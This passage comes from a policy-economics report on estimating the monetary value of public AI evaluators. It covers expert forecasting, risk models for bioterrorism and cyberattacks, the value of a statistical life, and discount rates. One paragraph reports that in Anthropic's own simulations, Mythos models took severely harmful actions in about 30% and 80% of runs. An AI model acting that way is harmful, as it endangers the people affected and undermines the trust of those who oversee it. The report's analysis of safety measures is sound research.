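| April | The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days | The centre may have become less effective before the halt |
| 2 June | An executive order told other agencies to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities | Secret tests may have replaced some of the public ones |
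| 12–30 June | The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Developers may have become more careful for fear of the same treatment |
| July | CAISI's next head resigned | Testing may have suffered as well as publication |
| July | NIST launched a new AI evaluation platform | Users gained another source of test results |
| By November | Officials had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office | Developers may trust it less, or take it more seriously |

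*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the July launch. The executive order is the hardest change to separate from the halt, because officials paused the reports to carry it out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government also withheld evidence that might help, declining to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Because only a handful of major models are released each year, even a large effect would be hard to detect in these conditions.

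Britain offers a second possible experiment. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. An analyst could count the serious flaws that people find in each model after release. But Anthropic had changed its safeguards and security in the meantime, and only selected American organisations can use Mythos 5.1, so fewer people can find its flaws. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. An analyst who simply compared the two models might therefore conclude that skipping the institute's tests had made Mythos 5.1 safer.

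### No official valuation

No government appears to have published a study estimating the monetary value of an AI evaluator. Official accounts instead describe activity and list improvements. Ilott and Leung counted the models the British institute had tested and the agreements it had helped to reach, but did not estimate the harm it had prevented. NIST has commissioned studies of its other programmes for decades, but it relies on what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to make the case for CAISI's work with them.

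## How can the reduction in the probability of catastrophe be estimated?

The expected-loss formula uses two probabilities of catastrophe, p₀ without the public evaluator and p₁ with it. Analysts cannot estimate these from a historical record that contains no catastrophes, so they ask experts. In a conditional forecast, an expert estimates the probability of a harm with some measure in place and again without it. The difference is the expert's estimate of how much the measure reduces the risk.

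### An epidemic with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used this method for epidemics. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

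| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but a package of safeguards is in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards' effect should be measured from 1.25%, which makes the drop to 0.4% 0.85 percentage points. The study's abstract gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so a reader might think the drop was 1.1 points.

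That drop comes from the whole package, in which developers keep their best models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's refusals), and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts did not estimate how much of the drop comes from testing. A public evaluator helps with only part of the package, by finding jailbreaks for developers to fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards on the models account for half of the 0.85-point drop and would work nine-tenths as well if no public evaluator tested them. Public testing would then reduce the probability by about 0.04 points, a twentieth of the package's effect.

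Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If people stuck to their conditional forecasts, later estimates should have been closer to 1.5%. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters after that result, the median was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). These forecasters may have been counting on safeguards, or the result may have seemed less alarming once it had happened.

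### Conditions and causes

A conditional forecast can give the wrong estimate of a causal effect even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that what happens if a party wins an election is not necessarily caused by its victory, because a bad economy might both help the party win and continue afterwards.

Funding for an AI evaluator has the same problem, because Congress is more likely to pay for testing after a scare. In this invented example, a larger budget cuts the risk by a fifth, whether or not there was a scare the year before.

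| Preceding year | Chance of such a year | Chance that Congress raises the budget | Risk without the increase | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Two-thirds of the budget increases follow an alarming year, so a correct conditional forecast would put the risk at 1.7% if Congress raises the budget and 0.6% if it does not. Treating this difference as the effect of the money would wrongly imply that testing nearly triples the risk.

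One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides the budget. Alexander describes another, which is to forecast separately for every combination of the other important circumstances and compare forecasts that differ only in the budget. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

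### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

An event tree breaks a catastrophe into steps, each with a probability given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole path. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this method to assess the risk from the corrosion cavity at the Davis-Besse reactor.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built such a model for attacks in which one to five people make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He compared today's risk with the risk if AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and planning, and no new safeguards were added. The table shows both values where AI changes an entry.

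| Step | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share who would not be stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number who would try each year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

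Righetti labels the third row of his tables as the share who would be caught, but elsewhere he calls it the operational success rate, and that label fits his other figures better.

The last row adds up to 0.0081 attacks a year today and 0.0568 with the AI coach. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His own simulations, which also vary the inputs, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

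Nearly half of the increase in risk depends on Righetti's guess that AI would make graduates and others twice as willing to try, since they would have a better chance of success. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%. The evidence on motives is also the weakest in the model. For the poison ricin, public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Government agencies may have secret information that would narrow this range.

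*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage if it does. It makes these estimates first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers using AI at different skill levels on two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, in what is called a Delphi study. To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues used AI models to simulate the experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

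In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the risk. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases than the human experts and were more confident, which is a reason to distrust their ranges. The models estimate total yearly damage, so to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst would have to separate the rare, very large attacks from the rest.

### Stories for underwriters

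An event tree covers only the paths that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main weakness of AI risk analysis, because many possible harms have never happened and nobody has imagined them. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the estimates, and the teams would repeat the process.

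American insurers already estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In a 2024 exercise, the government described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a specified wind speed. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, but not how likely the attack was. This is a good precedent for asking underwriters how large a loss would be, but it does not show that they can estimate the probability of an attack that has never happened.

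Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible, because a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Their method could also be used to value an evaluator if the underwriters estimated each story's probability twice, with the evaluator and without it. For stories that do not overlap,

annual benefit = Σ (p₀ᵢ − p₁ᵢ) × Lᵢ,

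where i numbers the stories. A new story raises the estimate of total risk, but it adds to the evaluator's value only if testing would make that story less likely.

### Noise in small differences

An evaluator's effect is probably small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast of risk either with or without the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator cuts a risk from 1.25% to 1.20%, and an expert's error on each figure has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the two errors are independent, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, more than five times the true effect. Averaging over 46 such experts would reduce this to 0.04 points, which is still close to the true effect of 0.05 points.

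It helps to ask the same person for both probabilities, with and without the evaluator, because someone who overestimates one will probably overestimate the other. If the correlation between the errors is 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.03 points. But people tend to give round numbers, and two answers of "about 1%" don't show that the evaluator is useless. It is often better to ask directly for the percentage by which the evaluator reduces the risk.

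A change in a group's median forecast can also mislead, because it can differ from the change a typical member expects. For example, if one expert thinks a measure would leave a risk at 0.1%, another thinks it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%, and a third thinks it would cut it from 2% to 1.9%, the group's median falls by 0.6 percentage points, but the median expected drop is only 0.1 points. The 0.85-point drop in the epidemic study is a difference between medians, so it may not be what a typical participant expected.

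The average probability matters more than the median when calculating an expected loss. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% should act as if it were 0.37%, not 0.1%. Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to 12.75% with the AI coach. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, the averages are about 0.35% and 2.6%. The increase from AI is then 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. However, one participant with an extreme view can change an average a lot.

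### When experts disagree 200-fold

Among Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters, a quarter put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. Even if they all agreed that an evaluator cuts the risk by 5% in relative terms, the two groups' estimates of the benefit would differ at least 200-fold. Views on AI catastrophe in general are further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

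Righetti asked six experts and five leading forecasters to review his model. Their medians were close to his, at 0.1% today and 0.6% with the AI coach, but some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. The agreement between medians is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, and he had drawn on the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey for several inputs.

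Event trees can also underestimate risk when the people who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose that a tenth of would-be attackers are skilled and get through each of two steps half the time, while the rest get through each step 1% of the time. On average, 5.9% succeed at each step, and multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 0.35% complete both. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, because the same skilled people succeed at both. Righetti reduces this problem by treating PhDs, graduates and others separately, but skill and motivation also vary within each group.

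### How well have forecasters judged AI?

Forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. An AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems appeared in September 2026. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one in 2026 only months before that.

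The forecasting record is more mixed than these examples suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for several benchmarks were close, including 40% for a mathematics test on which AI scored 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters here because hacking is one of the main things public evaluators test, and Cybench is one of the two benchmarks in Murray and colleagues' model.

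Forecasters who expect a dangerous ability to arrive later than it does will also underestimate what an evaluator could prevent before the predicted date. They can avoid part of this error by assuming the ability has arrived, as in the epidemic study, but someone must then estimate how likely that assumption is.

Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI helps people in practice, so it would be wrong simply to raise every estimate. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making viruses. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the three main tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 17 virologists predicted 30% and 40%, which was further off than the superforecasters' 8% and 16%.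 But the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and newer ones may help more.

After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have been responding to those rather than to the results.

Forecasting an evaluator's effect on risk also requires predicting how companies and governments will respond to its findings. Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have done worse at predicting politics and culture. AI forecasters may not yet make up for this weakness. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested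 them about a year earlier. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) now collects conditional forecasts from several AI models and presents them as a way to study the effects of policy.

### A stated range or an unstated guess

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, so they partly agree with a critic who might say that, with errors this large, numbers only make guesses look scientific. They publish the figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when one expert calls a risk "serious" and another calls it "remote".

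Without a published estimate, decision-makers usually rely on an unwritten one. A legislator who votes against funding an evaluator, for example, is acting on some view of how much danger it removes. Publishing the estimate lets critics test its assumptions. In Righetti's model, they can reject the assumption that AI makes people more willing to attack, and see that the increase in risk falls by almost half. Even a wide range can settle a decision if every value in it supports the same choice.

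This defence holds only if the range is reported with the estimate, and NIST left it out when announcing the value of its encryption standard. The range must also reflect uncertainty about the model itself. Murray and colleagues' simulations can account for the experts' uncertainty about each input, but not for a type of attack missing from the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the questions that this kind of modelling still has to answer.

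### Questions about a public evaluator

None of these studies asked what a public evaluator contributes. A survey that did would have to name the evaluator, the harm and the period, and say what happens to everyone else if the evaluator closes. For Britain's AI Security Institute, the questions might read:

1. Suppose the institute keeps its present staff and budget until the end of 2028. What is the probability that people cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000?
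2. Suppose instead that it closes on 1 January 2027 because of a coin toss, and that developers, private testers and other governments respond as you would expect. What is the probability now?
3. By what percentage does keeping the institute open change the risk? Give a middle estimate and a range that you are 90% sure contains the answer.
4. What share of people who seek an AI model's help with a biological attack in 2028 would get useful help if the institute stayed open, and what share if it closed?
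5. Will the institute find a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's next leading model before its release?
6. Of the serious flaws that the institute reports to developers in 2027, what share will private testers also find within three months?

The second question accounts for the possibility that others would replace some of the institute's work, so the answer measures counterfactual value. Forecasters can use the third to say that the institute makes things worse, for example by running a dangerous test or giving false reassurance.

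The fourth provides a check on the first two. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.55% with the institute and 0.60% without it, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points. The same forecaster thinks that 30% of would-be attackers would get useful help from AI with the institute open and 33% with it closed. In Righetti's model, AI help adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk if everyone can get it. If the added risk is proportional to the share who can, the institute removes 0.03 × 0.9, or about 0.03 percentage points. This is less than the forecast reduction of 0.05, so the forecaster should reconsider the answers or explain what else the institute does to reduce the risk. The share has to cover help from every available model, including open-weight ones.

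People could check the answers to the last two questions within a year or two, although developers would have to release the figures for the sixth. An analyst could then give more weight to forecasters who did well on them. Skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting epidemics, but it is relevant to judging whether the institute finds flaws that others miss.

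## What is a smaller chance of catastrophe worth in money?

Suppose a forecaster thinks that keeping Britain's AI Security Institute open cuts the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.05 percentage points. That is 50 fewer expected deaths. To compare this benefit with the institute's budget, an analyst needs to put a monetary value on each death avoided, and governments already use such a value.

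### What people pay to avoid small risks

The value of a statistical life is the sum of many small payments for reduced risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total and expect one fewer death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The 2012 figure was $9.1 million, and prices and incomes have risen since.

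Economists estimate the value of a lower risk of death in two ways, which the National Science and Technology Council's *Advancing the Frontiers of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2024) calls revealed and stated preference. In revealed preference studies, they look at real choices, such as what people spend on smoke alarms or how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. If workers who face an additional 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death earn $1,420 a year more than similar workers, they are accepting $14.2 million per expected death. In stated preference studies, economists ask people in surveys what they would pay for a lower risk. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. Either kind of estimate can be wrong, because workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs and survey respondents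 don't spend real money.

Reducing the chance of a million deaths by one in 100,000 prevents ten expected deaths, which is worth $142 million at the US figure. That is 14 times the yearly budget of the American testing centre, but the change in probability is far too small for any forecaster to detect. If all the deaths would be American, this is 43 cents per resident, and each resident's risk falls by 3 in 100 million. Economists usually study reductions of around 1 in 10,000, so the calculation assumes that people value much smaller reductions proportionally.

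It also counts only deaths. One estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, based on a projected 625,000 deaths. That is about $26 million per death, nearly twice the official value of a life.

Some analysts would also adjust the value for the kind of death. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher figure for deaths from engineered pandemics and nuclear winter, because British and American officials have recommended a higher figure for cancer deaths. Such adjustments are contentious. The US consumer safety regulator proposed doubling the value for children but withdrew the proposal in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

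### A case that counts only people now alive

Many arguments for preventing catastrophes depend on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more even if those people count for nothing. Their argument has four premises:

1. The danger is substantial. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give 17%, or about 1.85% per decade.
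2. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
3. A ten-year package of measures, including vaccines, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion and cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. The government should value these lives as it values lives saved by road safety or clean air.

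The package would then save about 180,000 American lives in expectation (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million). At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share is about $517 billion. With the figures Shulman and Thornley think more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit-cost ratio is over 20.

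Ord's estimates are not used in this calculation, but they make the third premise more believable, since a cut of 0.1 percentage points is only about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk. Shulman and Thornley defend that premise by asking readers to imagine many worlds consistent with the evidence. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. This figure is their judgement, and on the cautious figures the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true cut is below about 0.06 points.

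The result also depends on the measure of benefit. Health economists often value years of healthy life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per year, the package is worth $412 billion and barely passes, but at $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, it is worth half as much and fails. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and was never adjusted for inflation or growth.

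Even if the whole package passes a cost-benefit test, some parts of it may not. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of spending, of which up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and they give no separate figure for public testing.

Their argument about ordinary pandemics is more secure because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, a risk of about 1% a year. At the $16 trillion estimate, cutting that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. For AI, only harms such as fraud have a record that would support a similar calculation.

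### How much of national income?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tackles AI directly. In his model, a typical person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After a period of T years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

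where u is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the life that remains after the danger has passed, and β discounts it to the present. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival. Jones rearranges this condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income to spend, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, which Jones considers cautious, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of income.

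In the full model, the baseline risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
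| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. The answer averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

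These shares are too high given Jones's own value of life. At his figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% a year for ten years comes to $134,000 per person. That spending cuts each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to mix its units, because it counts the protection from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten years, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend at the baseline would be zero. The simulations have the same problem.

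The same correction divides the 1.8% by ten, which still leaves 0.18% of GDP, or about $50 billion a year. That is 5,000 times the American testing centre's budget. The two versions give different results because the rule of thumb assumes a value for η, whereas the full model derives it from how much risk a year's GDP can remove.

Jones differs most from Shulman and Thornley over that last assumption. In Jones's baseline, the first trillion dollars cuts the risk by about 0.012 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package cuts it by 0.25 points per trillion, about 20 times as much. The two analyses use similar values for a life, and neither has data on how much a dollar of prevention reduces the risk. Better evidence on that would help more in deciding how much to spend than a more precise value of life would.

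### Losses without a limit

All these calculations assume that expected losses are finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that they may be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

An invented series of disasters shows how this can happen. The smallest has a 1% chance and would cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. Each later one would cost twice as much as the one before. If each is also 40% as likely as the one before, the expected losses shrink by a fifth at each step and add up to $5 billion. If each is 60% as likely, the expected losses grow by a fifth at each step and their total has no limit. An analyst who stopped after ten disasters would get $26 billion, and one who stopped after 20 would get $187 billion.

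Weitzman argued that climate policy faces the second kind of series. Scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so its probability falls slowly as the warming gets worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. In a common economic model, the harm from losing another dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that people would give up almost everything today to reduce the danger. Weitzman recognised that in practice an analyst would have to cap the loss, using something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation, but the answer would then depend heavily on the cap.

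William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and ruin is infinitely bad. If ruin were infinitely bad, society would pay unlimited sums to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, and it does not. Governments can also change course as they learn more, which makes the worst outcomes less likely.

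Nordhaus's reply is a convincing defence of using cost-benefit analysis at all. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the loss can't exceed $4.7 quadrillion, the value for the deaths of all 330 million Americans. Reducing the chance of that loss by one in a million is worth $4.7 billion, which is large but finite. Weitzman's warning still applies below that ceiling, because the rarest and worst outcomes can make up most of the total. An analyst should therefore show how much of an estimate comes from them.

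### Why catastrophes interact

A government usually faces several possible catastrophes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that it should not value averting each one separately and then fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs.

In their model, each catastrophe would destroy part of everyone's consumption. Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up permanently to avert one catastrophe, and τ the share that averting it would cost. With a standard degree of risk aversion, the benefit is B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and the cost is K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1. Benefits add up across catastrophes, but costs multiply, so the government should choose the projects that maximise

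(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s).

Suppose there are two catastrophes. People would give up 30% of their consumption to avert either one alone, and averting each costs 25%.

| Catastrophes averted | 1 + benefits | Combined cost factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Both | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.04 |

Each project is worth its cost on its own, yet the government should fund only one. Averting the first catastrophe makes people richer in future, so a later loss would hurt them less compared with giving up consumption now. They would then pay only 23% to avert the second, which is less than that project costs.

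Removing one risk can also make removing another more valuable. If two independent disasters each have a 20% chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 64% to 80%, a gain of 16 points. Removing the other then gains 20 points. Preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore worth more if pandemics and nuclear war no longer threaten to kill everyone.

These effects are small for a single evaluator, because its budget is a tiny share of national income. They matter more for spending on the scale Jones considers, or when someone adds up separate valuations of many prevention programmes.

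### The discount rate

The discount rate matters more the longer the benefits take to arrive. The table shows the present value of a $100 million benefit.

| Discount rate | In 3 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $96m | $86m | $64m |
| 3% | $92m | $74m | $41m |
| 7% | $82m | $51m | $13m |

An evaluator that prevents harm from this year's models loses little to discounting at any of these rates.

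US agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. Its 2003 version requires results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3% rate represents how society weighs the present against the future, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version.

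In Britain, the Treasury's Green Book sets the rate for public spending. Until this year it was 3.5%, from the formula

r = δ + μg + L.

Here δ is impatience (0.5%), μ is how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer (1), g is expected growth (2%), and L is catastrophic risk (1%). In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 3%, partly because they expect slower growth. The government has since adopted 3% as its headline rate, according to the University of York (2026).

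Freeman and Groom also recommended a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which help most when society is doing badly and each pound is worth more to people. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures to prevent the largest terrorist attacks. A public AI evaluator's work resembles the second example, but an analyst would have to persuade the Treasury that it qualifies. One objection is that AI may be most dangerous in a future where it has also made people much richer. A prevented loss would then be worth less to them than the lower rate implies.

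### People in other countries

The $142 million in the earlier example assumes that every death would be American. If the million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4% would be American, and the same cut in risk would be worth about $6 million to the United States.

Under the 2003 circular, US agencies focus on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version allowed them to count global effects in some situations. The Green Book covers costs and benefits to UK society.

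These rules can lead every country to spend too little on a shared danger. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. AI testing has the same problem, because a fix prompted by British testers also protects users everywhere else.

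A global estimate also needs a value for lives abroad. People with lower incomes can pay less to avoid risk, so basing the value on their own willingness to pay would give lives in poor countries a lower value. Using the American figure for everyone avoids that, but the total no longer reflects what people would pay.

### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Suppose, with invented figures, that each future generation is worth as much as the present one and that they arrive 50 years apart. At a 7% discount rate, future generations add about 4% to the loss. They add 30% at 3% and 155% at 1%, and at a zero rate the added loss grows without limit.

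Shulman and Thornley leave future people out of their argument for two reasons. Many voters do not accept that failing to create them is an overwhelming loss. A government that did accept this would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose their support.

Official guidance deals mainly with future people who will exist in any case, and none of the rules or proposals below sets a value on people who would never be born. Under the 2003 circular, US agencies may add a calculation using a lower discount rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. Britain has used lower rates for distant years since 2003. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% for standard projects from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76, with a separate welfare analysis beyond 125 years. They also want departments to show undiscounted benefits over time, so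 that ministers can consider fairness between generations separately.

### Benefits lost to delay

Testing can also impose a loss on the public if it delays a useful model. The loss is the difference in value between the new model and the one people would use in the meantime. In the earlier release example, a public test was worth $153 million before the cost of running it. If the new model would be worth $4 billion a year more to the public than the old one, a two-week delay would cost $154 million and cancel the gain.

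The value of a statistical life also applies to lives lost when a model is delayed. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 more lives a year, a two-week delay would lead to about 38 more deaths, valued at roughly $550 million. Jones found in earlier work that if AI lowers death rates, people might reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much value customers would lose from a much longer delay. In one scenario, a developer puts all its computing power into safety research before returning to its normal path of development. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The inputs come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not convert the lost value and the reduced risk into a common unit. The example still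 suggests that a long delay can be worthwhile if the danger is that high and the time goes into effective safety work.

Lost benefits are a cost under both governments' guidance, although neither has a special rule for delayed AI. A valuation should count only the delay that public testing adds, which is zero if evaluators finish while the developer is still running its own tests.

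## What does a full estimate for a public AI evaluator look like?

A full estimate adds up several kinds of benefit, some much easier to measure than others. An analyst can build it in layers, starting with savings that an accountant could check and ending with the reduced chance of a catastrophe. If the analyst shows the total after each layer, readers who distrust the later layers can use the total from the last one they believe.

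Link and Scott reviewed 17 of NIST's studies and found that they largely estimated avoided costs, because faster research, better quality and larger market shares have too many causes to credit to one agency. The studies described those other benefits in words rather than figures. Link and Scott also warn against comparing ratios between studies, since one study may quantify more of the benefits than another. An estimate that shows each layer separately avoids that problem.

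### Four layers

Take a public evaluator that costs $10 million a year. All the figures for it are invented.

**Testing costs saved for others.** Forty teams in other governments, universities and companies use the evaluator's free software. Only 15 would have built their own, at $120,000 a year each. The rest would have used another free tool or not tested at all. The 15 teams each spend $20,000 a year adapting the software, so together they save $1.5 million a year. This layer of the estimate is the most reliable because the teams can check it against their own accounts.

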